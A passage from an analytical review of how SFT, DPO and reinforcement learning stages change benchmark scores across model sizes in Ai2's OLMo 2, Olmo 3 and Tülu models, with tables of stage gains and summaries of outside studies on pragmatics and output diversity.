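| DPO, average | +3.7 | +4.5 | +5.4 | +7.1 | rises |
| DPO, MATH | +0.9 | +5.0 | +5.7 | +10.9 | rises |
| DPO, GSM8K | +6.9 | +8.0 | +6.0 | +7.3 | no trend |
| DPO, IFEval | +16.6 | +6.1 | +11.6 | +11.4 | no trend |
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | +7.1 | +17.7 | +26.8 | +27.2 | rises |
| DPO, safety | −3.3 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −1.9 | no trend |
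| RLVR, average | +2.1 | +0.6 | +1.4 | 0.0 | no trend |
| RLVR, MATH | +6.6 | +2.2 | +4.0 | +2.9 | no trend |
| RLVR, GSM8K | +9.3 | +2.5 | +5.1 | +1.9 | no trend |
| RLVR, IFEval | +3.0 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +1.8 | no trend |
| RLVR, AlpacaEval 2 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.3 | no trend |
| RLVR, safety | −2.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.0 | no trend |

The scores in Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-Instruct* (2024), the 13B model card, match the paper's on most tests but not on safety and BigBenchHard. DPO lowers the 13B model's BigBenchHard score by 1.7 points on the card but raises it by 1.5 in the paper. Ai2 may have rescored the same checkpoints with newer evaluation code.

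Ai2 retrained the 7B and 13B models after finding that the first versions split text into tokens differently from their base models. The 32B card lists 7B and 13B scores that seem to belong to the first versions, and comparing them with the retrained models' scores gives a rough idea of how much repeated runs can vary. On IFEval, the 7B model scores 75.6 on that card and 72.3 after retraining. This difference is larger than any RLVR gain on IFEval in the table, although the token fix may account for some of it. When Ai2 repeated only the DPO stage at 13B, the new model was roughly on par with the original, and Ai2 attributes the slight differences partly to random seeds.

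### Why DPO gained more at 32B

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the rise in DPO's average gain with model size. Without it, the gains are 3.3 points at 1B, 3.0 at 7B, 3.0 at 13B and 4.8 at 32B, so only the 32B model stands out. The trend on AlpacaEval 2 itself disappears when the gains are measured in log-odds (1.45, 1.23, 1.56 and 1.36, from the smallest model to the largest). The 1B model won only 2.4% of its comparisons before DPO, so a fourfold increase in its odds added just 7 points.

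On MATH, by contrast, the gain from DPO rises with model size, both in points and as a share of errors removed. DPO removed 1% of the 1B model's errors, 7% at 7B, 8% at 13B and 17% at 32B. The 5.2-point gap between the 13B and 32B gains is almost four times its standard error, even with all four scores treated as independent, so chance in the choice of problems doesn't explain it, though differences in the training recipe might.

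The 32B model learned from more reliable maths answers than the 7B and 13B models did. For the later SFT mix, Ai2 generated five solutions to each synthetic maths problem and kept only the problems where a majority agreed on the answer. Walsh and colleagues applied the same filtering to the chosen answers in the 32B preference data. Ai2 did not filter the 7B and 13B data this way, so the chosen answers in their preference pairs were more likely to be well written but wrong.

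The 32B model also had the highest DPO learning rate, twice the 7B model's and two and a half times the 13B model's. In Tülu 3, Ai2 lowered the rate for larger models, and DPO's gains shrank with size. Walsh and colleagues found that OLMo 2 needed much higher rates than Llama 3.1 had. At 32B they tried rates up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and chose 2 × 10⁻⁶. At 7B they chose 1 × 10⁻⁶, the highest rate they tried, so a higher one might have produced a larger gain than the published one. But the learning rate can't fully explain how the gains differ by size, because the 13B model had a lower rate than the 7B and still gained slightly more on average.

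Tuning may help explain why the two series show opposite trends. Ai2 could do very little tuning on the 405B Tülu model. The 32B OLMo model came after the 7B and 13B releases and had its own search over five SFT learning rates and five DPO learning rates.

Another likely reason is that some of the preference answers came from models that were still much better at math than the 32B OLMo model. It scored 35.9 on MATH after SFT, while three of the models that wrote answers, Qwen 2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, score between 70 and 78. The 405B Tülu model had already reached 63.4 after SFT, and DPO lowered its score. If DPO's gain depends on how much better the answers in the data are than the model's own, it could rise with size in one series and fall in another. The 8B Tülu model partly fits this idea, since it started from a similar MATH score, 31.5, and gained 10.5 points, almost the same as the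 32B OLMo model.

Results on the unseen tests give mixed support for a real size effect:

| Gain on unseen tests | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, average of five tests | +2.0 | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| DPO, DeepMind Mathematics | −1.3 | −1.7 | +1.1 |
| DPO, IFEval-OOD | +1.1 | +1.4 | +6.4 |
| RLVR, average of five tests | +0.4 | −0.3 | +1.1 |
| RLVR, DeepMind Mathematics | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| RLVR, IFEval-OOD | +1.4 | +0.7 | +6.3 |

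DPO's average gain is again largest at 32B, helped by 7.0 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. So the 32B model improved on more than the tests Ai2 was tuning for. In mathematics, however, DPO added 10.9 points on MATH but only 1.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. As in Tülu 3, part of the MATH gain probably came from improvements in how models present their answers.

DPO raised the 13B model's IFEval score by 11.6 points, compared with 6.1 for the 7B model. Unlike the 7B preference mix, the 13B mix included 10,794 WildChat prompts with added constraints. These prompts may have contributed to the larger gain, much as the Persona IF pairs did for the smallest Tülu 3 model.

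### Extra rounds of reinforcement learning

In the 7B and 13B results, the effect of extra training can be mistaken for an effect of model size. After DPO, the two models scored almost the same on GSM8K, 82.6 and 82.3, so they had about the same room to improve. RLVR then added 2.5 points at 7B and 5.1 at 13B, which makes it look twice as effective on the larger model.

But the 7B model had one round of RLVR and the 13B model had three. Both started with the mixed set of prompts from Tülu 3. After that first round, Walsh and colleagues noticed that the 13B model did worse on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version. They added a second round on GSM8K problems alone and a third on MATH problems alone, starting each with a fresh value model. The GSM8K score rose in both. The published gain is therefore a sum of three parts:

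$$G_{\text{RLVR}}(13\text{B}) = g_1 + g_2 + g_3 = 5.1.$$

Suppose the first round removed the same share of errors at 13B as the only round did at 7B, which was 2.5 out of 17.4 points, or 14%. The 13B model had 17.7 points of errors left, so $g_1$ would be 2.5, and the two extra rounds would have added the other 2.6. RLVR would then be equally effective at both sizes, and the entire difference would come from the additional training.

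This is a supposition, but readers can test part of it by scoring the checkpoint from the second round on GSM8K, which would separate $g_3$ from the rest. Ai2 released that checkpoint as *OLMo-2-1124-13B-Instruct-RLVR2* (2024), though the text of its model card describes the 7B model, apparently by mistake.

Ai2 also ran the extra rounds because a score was disappointing. If the 13B model had done well after one round, Ai2 would presumably have stopped there, as it did at 7B. Training until the result looks good tends to inflate the measured gain on the tests that prompted the extra training. On DeepMind Mathematics, which contains a different kind of maths problem, RLVR added 1.4 points at both 7B and 13B, even though the 13B model had two more rounds of maths training. This is consistent with such inflation.

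The 1B and 13B models, which had more than one round of RLVR, gained more from it on MATH, GSM8K and IFEval than the 7B and 32B models did. On a single test, these two models would have the largest gains by chance one time in six, and the three tests are related, so the pattern is suggestive at best. It also holds on GSM8K when the gain is measured as the share of errors removed, which was 23% at 1B and 29% at 13B, but 14% at 7B and 13% at 32B.

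However, the number of rounds is a crude measure of training. The 32B model's single round had produced 573,440 answers by the released checkpoint, whereas the 7B run was limited to 100,000. Despite far more training, the 32B model removed about the same share of GSM8K errors as the 7B. It may have had less to learn from these questions because it had already practised them in pretraining. Training on a narrower set of problems could also matter more than the number of answers, since each of the 13B model's last two rounds concentrated on one test.

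Ai2 saved the weights of the 1B and 32B models every 20 steps during RLVR, so someone could compare the models' gains after equal numbers of steps. This would be a better comparison than one based on final scores, which depend on when Ai2 stopped training. It would still need to account for the models' different starting points, as the 1B model got 41% of GSM8K questions wrong after DPO and the 32B model got 14% wrong.

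RLVR's average gain of zero at 32B is misleading, because a 6.0-point fall in safety cancelled out gains elsewhere. Without the safety score, RLVR added an average of 2.6 points at 1B, 0.7 at 7B, 1.7 at 13B and 0.7 at 32B. The clearest sign that RLVR taught the 32B model something general is its 6.3-point gain on the unfamiliar constraints in IFEval-OOD. It gained only 1.8 points on IFEval itself, where it already scored 83.8.

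On MATH, DPO and RLVR together added 7.5 points at 1B, 7.2 at 7B, 9.7 at 13B and 13.8 at 32B in OLMo 2. In Tülu 3, the combined gain fell from 12.2 points at 8B to 3.9 at 405B. The two families' sizes hardly overlap, so the combined gain could in principle rise up to some size and then fall. But the differences in base models, data and settings could also explain the contrast on their own.

It is unclear whether answers grew longer at some sizes than at others. Walsh and colleagues plot the mean answer length during RLVR at 7B and 13B but give no values in the text, and they report no lengths after SFT or DPO. The limit on answer length was 2,048 tokens at 7B, 13B and 32B.

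### Safety scores

DPO lowered the safety average at every OLMo 2 size, as it did at every Tülu 3 size. RLVR then lowered it further at all four OLMo 2 sizes, by far the most at 32B, but raised it in the largest Tülu 3 model, which is hard to reconcile with a general effect of size. The choice of algorithm fits the OLMo 2 results better, since the average fell by 2.3 and 6.0 points in the two models trained with GRPO and by 0.4 and 0.6 points in the two trained with PPO. Tülu 3.1, an 8B model that Ai2 trained with GRPO, also scored somewhat lower on safety. None of the RLVR prompts reward a model for refusing a harmful request, so only the KL penalty preserves that behaviour, and it does so less effectively in a long run with a low β. If the 32B run used the β of 0.01 given in the training command, it used the same value as Tülu 3.1.

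Even the safety ranking of the finished models depends on the source. Ai2's 32B model card lists 85.9 for the 32B model and 77.5 for the 13B, which suggests that the larger model is safer. The paper gives the same 85.9 for the 32B model but 89.7 for the retrained 13B.

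## Olmo 3: the stages at 7B and 32B

Olmo 3 comes in only two sizes, but at each size Ai2 trained both a Think model, which reasons at length, and a more direct Instruct model. Ai2 also released the 32B Think model twice, after a shorter and a longer run of reinforcement learning (RL). The series therefore offers evidence on how much the gains from each training stage depend on the kind of model and the length of RL training, as well as on size.

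Olmo 3 launched in November 2025, according to Ai2's December newsletter (Ai2, 2025). The Instruct model was then available only at 7B, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Olmo 3.1 added a 32B Instruct model and a 32B Think model that had been trained for longer. Data Phoenix reports that this release came less than a month after the launch. Ai2's published news since August 2026 includes no newer chat series in several sizes, so Olmo 3 is probably still the latest.

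### Two lines from one base model

Ai2 trained each Think model from the base model with SFT, then DPO, then RL. Each Instruct model starts from the Think SFT checkpoint of the same size and goes through its own SFT, DPO and RL stages. Ai2's model card for *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* lists a separate checkpoint for every stage of the Think and Instruct models at both 7B and 32B.

Ettinger and colleagues tested this starting point at 7B by training an Instruct SFT model with and without the Think stage first. The Think stage raised the average over ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8 and hardly changed answer length.

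This shared history makes the gains from each stage harder to interpret in mathematics. The 32B Instruct model scores 74.4 on MATH after its own SFT, while the Think SFT checkpoint scores 95.6. The drop is presumably because the model no longer writes long solutions, not because it lost the ability to solve the problems. DPO and RL may therefore be partly restoring performance that the model already had.

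The two sizes had more similar pretraining than the OLMo 2 models did. Ai2 pretrained the 7B model on 5.9 trillion tokens and the 32B on 5.5 trillion. Their Think SFT datasets are also almost identical. However, Ai2 developed the post-training recipe on models of 7B or smaller and then quickly applied it at 32B, so the smaller model got more tuning, as with Tülu 3.

### Preference pairs with a large contrast

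For Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, a judge rated answers from a varied pool of models. Too few open models showed their reasoning for Ai2 to build such a pool for the Think line, so it used a simpler method called delta learning. For every prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, with no judge comparing them. The method relies on the larger model writing better answers on average.

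The idea behind delta learning is that the difference between two answers matters more than the quality of either. DPO pushes the two answers in opposite directions, so the effects of whatever they share, such as topic and format, roughly cancel out, and the model learns mostly from their differences.

One experiment supports this. A 7B development model averaged 70.3 over ten tests after SFT. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, probably because the model had already learned from better examples. DPO instead raised it to 72.9, using the same kind of answers as the preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B's answers as the rejected ones.

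The result also weakens an explanation suggested for Tülu 3, that large models gain little from DPO unless the chosen answers are better than their own. After SFT, the 32B Think model matched Qwen3 32B on MATH (95.6 against 95.4) but scored lower on AlpacaEval (69.1 against 75.6). DPO then raised its AlpacaEval score to 78.6. Good chosen answers may matter less than rejected answers that are clearly worse.

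For the Instruct line, Ai2 switched off the Qwen models' reasoning and added pairs judged by GPT-4.1, along with some conversations of several turns. Ettinger and colleagues compared several versions of the data, starting from a 7B SFT checkpoint:

| Preference data | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| GPT-judged, with a newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
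| Same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| Same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Delta learning alone | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT-judged pairs | 60.4 |

Better models and a better judge did not help by themselves, apparently because nearly all the answers were now good and the pairs had little contrast. Making the rejected answers worse did help. Ai2 ran this comparison only at 7B, so it is unclear whether a 32B model needs a different amount of contrast.

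In trials with Instruct models, AlpacaEval scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME scores kept rising beyond that. Ai2 therefore tuned the dataset size and learning rate, and settled on 150,000 pairs for the 7B Think model and 200,000 for the 32B. It also limited training sequences to 16,000 tokens at 7B and 8,000 at 32B. Any difference between the two models' DPO gains could come from these choices rather than from model size.

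### Changes to reinforcement learning

Ai2 kept GRPO's basic method of comparing several answers to the same prompt, but changed how it turns rewards into updates. In the new version, OlmoRL, the advantage of answer *i* is simply

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G).$$

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group, which gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If only one of 16 answers is correct, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half are correct. Without this division, OlmoRL gives 0.94 and 0.5.

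OlmoRL also gives every token in a batch the same weight. If every answer had the same weight instead, each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer would receive a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer, which could encourage long wrong answers. OlmoRL discards groups whose answers all earn the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It also corrects for small differences in token probabilities between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model.

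Ai2 also let the model move further from its starting point. It dropped the KL penalty, and it raised the upper clipping limit so that a token's probability can rise more in one update than it can fall.

The rewards now cover four kinds of task. The Think dataset has 30,186 prompts each in mathematics and instruction following, 23,110 in programming and 21,387 in general chat. Programs check the first three kinds, for instance by running code on test cases. For chat, Qwen3 32B scores each answer between 0 and 1, so about a fifth of the Think prompts fall outside RLVR in the strict sense. The Instruct dataset has 171,950 prompts, with easier mathematics and programming and a larger share of chat.

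The 32B Think model trained on prompts chosen for the 7B. Ai2 had removed problems that the 7B DPO model solved in more than five of eight attempts, and it started from the same filtered set at 32B because it lacked time and compute. Many of the remaining problems were presumably easy for the larger model, although OlmoRL skipped those on which every answer was correct.

### Scores and stage gains

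IFBench tests instructions of kinds that IFEval does not cover. AIME has 30 problems a year, and the models answer each one 32 times. These are the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report:

| Model | Stage | MATH | AIME 2025 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | SFT | 94.4 | 57.6 | 77.9 | 30.0 | 43.9 | 65.8 |
| | DPO | 92.4 | 62.7 | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 | 67.7 |
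| | RL | 95.1 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | SFT | 95.6 | 66.2 | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| | DPO | 95.9 | 70.7 | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
| | RL, 750 steps (3.0) | 96.1 | 72.5 | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| | RL, 2,300 steps (3.1) | 96.2 | 78.1 | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 83.6 |
| Instruct 7B | SFT | 65.1 | 7.2 | 81.7 | 27.4 | 21.8 | 89.5 |
| | DPO | 79.6 | 20.4 | 82.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 | 89.9 |
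| | RL | 87.3 | 32.5 | 85.6 | 32.3 | 40.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | SFT | 74.4 | 8.2 | 87.7 | 29.7 | 42.2 | 92.1 |
| | DPO | 86.6 | 23.3 | 87.3 | 36.3 | 69.7 | 88.9 |
| | RL | 93.4 | 57.9 | 88.8 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 89.5 |

These scores are not comparable with those of earlier series, because Ai2 changed the test settings. The 7B OLMo 2 model, for example, scores 18.3 on AlpacaEval here and 29.1 in the OLMo 2 paper.

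The last column below gives the average gain over the 17 tests that both lines share:

| Stage gain | MATH | AIME 2025 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think DPO, 7B | −2.0 | +5.1 | −2.0 | −1.7 | +6.7 | +1.9 | +2.2 |
| Think DPO, 32B | +0.3 | +4.5 | −3.3 | −2.6 | +9.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Think RL, 7B | +2.7 | +1.9 | +12.3 | +13.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
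| Think RL, 32B, 750 steps | +0.2 | +1.8 | +8.4 | +13.2 | −4.4 | +3.5 | +1.7 |
| Think RL, 32B, 2,300 steps | +0.3 | +7.4 | +13.2 | +33.7 | −9.5 | +18.3 | +4.6 |
| Instruct DPO, 7B | +14.5 | +13.2 | +0.3 | +1.9 | +21.5 | +0.4 | +7.4 |
| Instruct DPO, 32B | +12.2 | +15.1 | −0.4 | +6.6 | +27.5 | −3.2 | +10.3 |
| Instruct RL, 7B | +7.7 | +12.1 | +3.6 | +3.0 | −2.4 | −2.3 | +4.2 |
| Instruct RL, 32B | +6.8 | +34.6 | +1.5 | +3.4 | −9.9 | +0.6 | +5.6 |

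Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. When Ai2 repeated its tests on the same models, scores typically varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 points on MATH, 0.9 on IFEval and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. Repeated training runs would add further variation. (For IFEval at 32B, the paper also has a second set of figures, in which DPO costs the Think model 1.4 points instead of 3.3.)

DPO's average gain was nearly the same at both sizes in the Think line but 2.9 points larger at 32B in the Instruct line. LiveCodeBench (programming), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and OMEGA (mathematics) account for about 70% of that difference. DPO lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 1.2 points at 7B and raised it by 14.2 at 32B. The 32B model may simply learn more from the preference pairs. The paper's tables give the Instruct model's SFT and DPO settings only for 7B, so the 32B model may also have been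 trained with different settings.

On AlpacaEval, DPO added more at 32B than at 7B for both Think and Instruct, whether measured in points or in log-odds (0.27 at 7B and 0.50 at 32B for Think, 1.01 and 1.15 for Instruct). RL then reversed part of the gain at 32B. From SFT to the final model, Instruct gained 19.1 points at 7B and 17.6 at 32B, so the larger model no longer had the larger gain.

The clearest case of RL helping more at 32B is mathematics. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME together, RL raised the Instruct model's score by 16.5 points at 7B and 33.6 at 32B. The two models started the stage only 7 points apart, so a ceiling effect can't explain the difference, but the tests have only 60 problems in total, which is a small sample. The 32B model's average gain from RL was larger only because of these two tests. Without them, RL added an average of 2.5 points at 7B and 1.8 at 32B.

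In the Think line, DPO lowered IFEval scores at both sizes before RL raised them, so part of RL's gain on that test only recovered what DPO had lost, much as happened with the 405B Tülu model on MATH. Measured from the SFT checkpoint, IFEval scores rose 10.3 points at 7B and 5.1 at 32B after 750 steps. The Think models all score above 92 on MATH, so MATH is no longer useful for comparing them.

Ai2 also ran 1,000 steps of RL from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoint of the 7B Think model. The average rose by 1.8 points from the weaker SFT checkpoint and 1.4 from the DPO checkpoint, but the DPO run still finished higher, at 74.1 against 71.9. The two runs ended level on OMEGA, a test whose training problems made up half the mathematics prompts, while the DPO run kept its lead on AlpacaEval.

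Safety scores depended far more on the kind of model than on its size. After SFT, both Think models scored about 65 and both Instruct models about 90. RL raised the Think models' scores at both sizes, even without a KL penalty. In OLMo 2, that penalty had seemed to be the only thing preserving refusals. Some of the chat prompts used in RL come from Tülu 3's SFT data, which included safety prompts, so the judge may have rewarded appropriate refusals.

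### Answer length as a design choice

The Think models give much longer answers than the models in earlier series. During RL, Ettinger and colleagues measured a mean of 14,628 tokens per answer, with a limit of 32,000. In the 7B run, answer length dipped slightly at first and then slowly increased. The growth was modest because SFT and DPO had already taught the model to reason at length.

Ai2 wanted the Instruct models to be brief, but its preference data favoured long answers, partly because the judge was biased towards length and partly because larger models write more than small ones. The chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the delta learning pairs, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. For chat and multi-turn conversations, Ai2 therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

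This length control made answers much shorter but lowered scores after DPO, particularly on MATH and AIME, where longer reasoning helps. Ai2 accepted the lower scores because its staff almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal tests. After RL, however, the model with length control performed better than the one without, and its training was more stable. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that at 7B, where RL limited answers to 8,000 tokens, a concise model could fit more useful reasoning within the limit.

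Length control can therefore reduce the gain from DPO and increase the gain from RL, even at the same model size. If Ai2 filtered more strictly at one size than at the other, that alone would make the gains differ between sizes. Ai2 tried several length limits and chose the final DPO model partly by weighing performance against length.

The 32B Instruct model's longer token limit during RL probably doesn't by itself explain its gain on AIME. The limit was 16,000 tokens for the 32B model and 8,000 for the 7B, but Ai2 tried both limits at both sizes and found that they hardly affected scores. It chose these limits because the 7B model with the longer limit and the 32B model with the shorter one behaved badly in informal tests. The 32B model may still have used more tokens per problem. Giving both sizes the same AIME problems with the same token budget would help show how much of the gain came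 from better reasoning rather than longer reasoning.

### The longer run behind Olmo 3.1

Ai2 stopped the first 32B Think run after 750 steps and released the result as Olmo 3. It then continued the run to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1. VentureBeat quotes Ai2 as saying the extension took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, almost ten times as many as the RL run for the 405B Tülu model used.

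Comparing steps 750 and 2,300 of RL at 32B is much cleaner than comparing model sizes, because the model, starting checkpoint and dataset stayed the same. Between those steps, the AIME 2025 score rose by 5.6 points, IFEval by 4.8 and IFBench by 20.5. AlpacaEval fell by 5.1 points, back to the SFT score of 69.1. At 7B, Ai2 had found that mixing chat with the other tasks kept AlpacaEval scores high during RL, but it did not prevent the decline at 32B.

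In the original releases, RL raised the average score by 1.7 points at 32B, after 750 steps, and by 2.8 points at 7B. In the revised 32B model, trained for 2,300 steps, the gain was 4.6 points. The original releases alone could therefore suggest that RL helps larger models less, but the longer run points to the opposite conclusion.

IFBench and safety account for much of the reversal. Without those two tests, the average RL gain is 2.1 points at 7B, and at 32B it is 0.8 after the short run and 1.8 after the long one. The IFBench gain is real progress on a test Ai2 treats as unseen, but some of the RL prompts used constraints from IFBench's training set. The 14.8-point rise in safety between the two 32B versions is harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues don't discuss it, and they describe most scores outside mathematics, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged, with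 AlpacaEval as the exception. The extra training may have changed what the model refuses, or Ai2 may have scored the two versions differently.

Ai2 stopped the extended 32B run at 2,300 steps because it ran out of compute, while performance was still improving. It did not release a similarly extended 7B Think model, so it is unknown whether the smaller model would have improved as much.

### What two sizes can show

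With two sizes, there is only one comparison per test and stage. It can show that DPO added more to this 32B model than to this 7B one, but not whether the gain rises steadily with size, levels off or changes direction in between. Some results appear in both lines, such as the larger AlpacaEval gain from DPO at 32B. However, the lines are not independent, because they share base models and Think SFT checkpoints.

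Comparing only two model sizes can be misleading. In OLMo 2, DPO's gain on IFEval was nearly twice as large at 32B as at 7B, but it was largest at 1B.

Intermediate checkpoints can help with the problem of unequal training, which adding more model sizes would not solve. Ai2 released these checkpoints for its RL runs, so readers can compare the 7B and 32B Think models after the same number of steps. This is harder for the Instruct models, where the AIME gains differed most, because a problem with saving checkpoints meant Ai2 could release only the last few from RL at 32B.

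## Independent studies of size and training stage

Ai2's own evaluations mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction following, chat and safety. Outside researchers have tested the released checkpoints on other tasks, using the same test for every size and stage. Another group trained seven sizes of a different model with identical reinforcement learning settings, a comparison that no Ai2 series offers.

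### Explaining what a speaker means

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tested pragmatic competence, the ability to work out what someone means beyond the literal words. Their test uses 650 short dialogues, each with two possible replies. For example, a person who is asked about going to the gym could admit to having been lazy lately or joke about never doing anything else on a Friday. Each dialogue appears twice, once for each reply, and the model has to explain the intention behind that reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the other.

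GPT-4.1 then compared explanations from two checkpoints of the same model and picked the one closer to a reference, which GPT-4o had written and three annotators had approved. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 picked the later checkpoint's explanation.

| Win rate of the later checkpoint (%) | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT against base | 73.1 | 72.4 | 43.2 | 73.7 | 61.3 |
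| DPO against SFT | 80.2 | 76.9 | 92.3 | 68.0 | 90.4 |
| DPO against base | 89.2 | 90.1 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 89.0 |

(The published shares for DPO against base at 13B add up to 101%, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

Judging by the middle row, DPO helps the largest model in each series far more. The DPO model's odds of beating the SFT model rise from 4:1 at 7B to 12:1 at 32B in OLMo 2, and from 2:1 at 8B to 9:1 at 70B in Tülu 3. With 650 dialogues, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points or less, so the choice of dialogues doesn't explain these differences.

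But SFT did less for the largest models. At 32B, GPT-4.1 chose the base model's explanations more often than the SFT model's, although Yu and colleagues say that explanations improved from base to SFT to DPO at every scale. In log-odds, SFT added 1.00 at 7B and subtracted 0.27 at 32B, while DPO added 1.40 at 7B and 2.48 at 32B, giving nearly equal totals of 2.40 and 2.21. DPO seems to have made the improvement at 32B that SFT had already made at 7B. In direct comparisons with the base model, the DPO model's win rate is also slightly lower at 32B than at 7B. In Tülu 3 that win rate is somewhat higher at 70B than at 8B, so the larger model may have a real advantage there, though a much smaller one than the middle row suggests.

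Length may account for part of the pattern. GPT-4.1 judged explanations of up to 256 tokens, and the win rates aren't corrected for length. If the larger SFT models wrote the shortest explanations and DPO lengthened those the most, as in Tülu 2, a judge that favours long answers would underrate SFT and overrate DPO at the larger sizes. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, DPO's gain in log-odds was smaller at 70B than at 8B in Tülu 3, whereas in this study it rises with model size from 0.75 to 2.24. The tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that length is responsible. Counting the tokens in each checkpoint's explanations would be one way to check.

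Yu and colleagues compared the judge's choices with human choices on 50 pairs for each type of comparison. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 for SFT against DPO but only 0.56 for base against SFT. The surprisingly weak result for SFT at 32B therefore comes from the comparison where the judge is least reliable. The 32B model also had a different SFT dataset and more pretraining than the 7B model, so the result may not be an effect of size.

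### Variety in stories and programs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured how post-training changes the variety of a model's output, using Tülu 2 at 7B and 70B and Tülu 3 at 8B and 70B. Variety matters when a user wants several different ideas rather than a single best answer.

For creative writing, they gave each model 100 story prompts and had a smaller version of GPT-4.1 rate the quality of the stories and the similarity between them. Variety alone is a poor goal, because random text is extremely varied. They therefore defined the effective diversity of two stories *a* and *b* as

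$$d(a, b) = q_a\, q_b\, (1 - s_{ab}),$$

where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the quality ratings and $s_{ab}$ is the similarity, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Two stories of quality 0.6 with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.18. Two better stories, of quality 0.9, score 0.20 even if their similarity is 0.75. A model can thus become more repetitive without losing effective diversity, provided that its stories improve.

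The table shows scores, multiplied by 100, before and after DPO. The models wrote stories from three types of prompt: one without examples, one with two examples, and one with two examples that included reasoning. The diversity rows average all three types, and the quality row averages the two without reasoning.

| SFT → DPO | Tülu 2 7B | Tülu 2 70B | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
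| Quality | 51.8 → 62.1 | 73.4 → 76.9 | 57.0 → 87.7 | 63.2 → 90.1 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | 68.1 → 60.6 | 52.6 → 46.8 | 58.6 → 31.6 | 55.1 → 27.4 |
| Effective diversity | 12.3 → 13.4 | 16.6 → 16.6 | 19.4 → 19.2 | 19.4 → 18.5 |

Diversity measured without regard to quality fell by 11% at both sizes of Tülu 2, and by 46% at 8B and 50% at 70B in Tülu 3. The drop varied much more between releases than between model sizes. The two releases differ in their base models, SFT stages and preference data, so the scores can't show which of these caused Tülu 3's larger drop.

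DPO raised quality more in the smaller model of each series, which had more room to improve. The change in effective diversity was also slightly more favourable in the smaller models, by about one point, but it depended far more on prompt style than on size. For the 70B Tülu 3 model, effective diversity fell by 5.0 points when the prompt had no examples and rose by 2.9 when it had two reasoned examples. The one-point difference is therefore weak evidence that model size affects how DPO changes diversity.

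These scores also conflict with one of the paper's main results. Shypula and colleagues pooled all sizes and prompts and report that DPO significantly increased the effective diversity of stories compared with SFT. But in the individual scores in their appendix, effective diversity rises in six of the twelve comparisons and falls in the other six, with an average change near zero. They may have calculated the two sets of results differently. They did not test whether the effect of DPO changes with size.

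SFT had a larger effect on effective diversity than DPO did, but this effect was larger at 70B in Tülu 2 and smaller at 70B in Tülu 3. In Tülu 2, SFT added 7.5 points at 7B and 9.7 at 70B. In Tülu 3, it added 10.0 at 8B and only 4.1 at 70B, where the base model started much higher. After RLVR, effective diversity in Tülu 3 was 0.3 points lower at 8B and 0.5 lower at 70B, differences too small to distinguish from no change.

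The programming part of the study measures diversity by running programs, so it needs no language model as judge. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program counts as valid if it runs without errors on every test input, and two programs count as different if their outputs differ on at least one input. Effective diversity was 2.49 standard deviations higher after RL than after SFT, but only 0.39 higher after DPO, which was not statistically significant. These two figures are not directly comparable, because Tülu 2 has no RL checkpoint, so the RL comparison includes only Tülu 3 models while the DPO comparison includes both releases. When Shypula and colleagues compared RL directly with DPO, they found no significant difference.

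### Which stage changes a behaviour at 7B

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied Ai2 models at 7B only, so the results say nothing about size. They do show that DPO isn't always the stage that matters most. The models read German texts and judged whether a human or an AI had written them. Laubrock measured how well the answers separated the two groups with

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC}),$$

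where AUC is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text, and *z* converts that probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A *d′* of 0 is chance level, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round.

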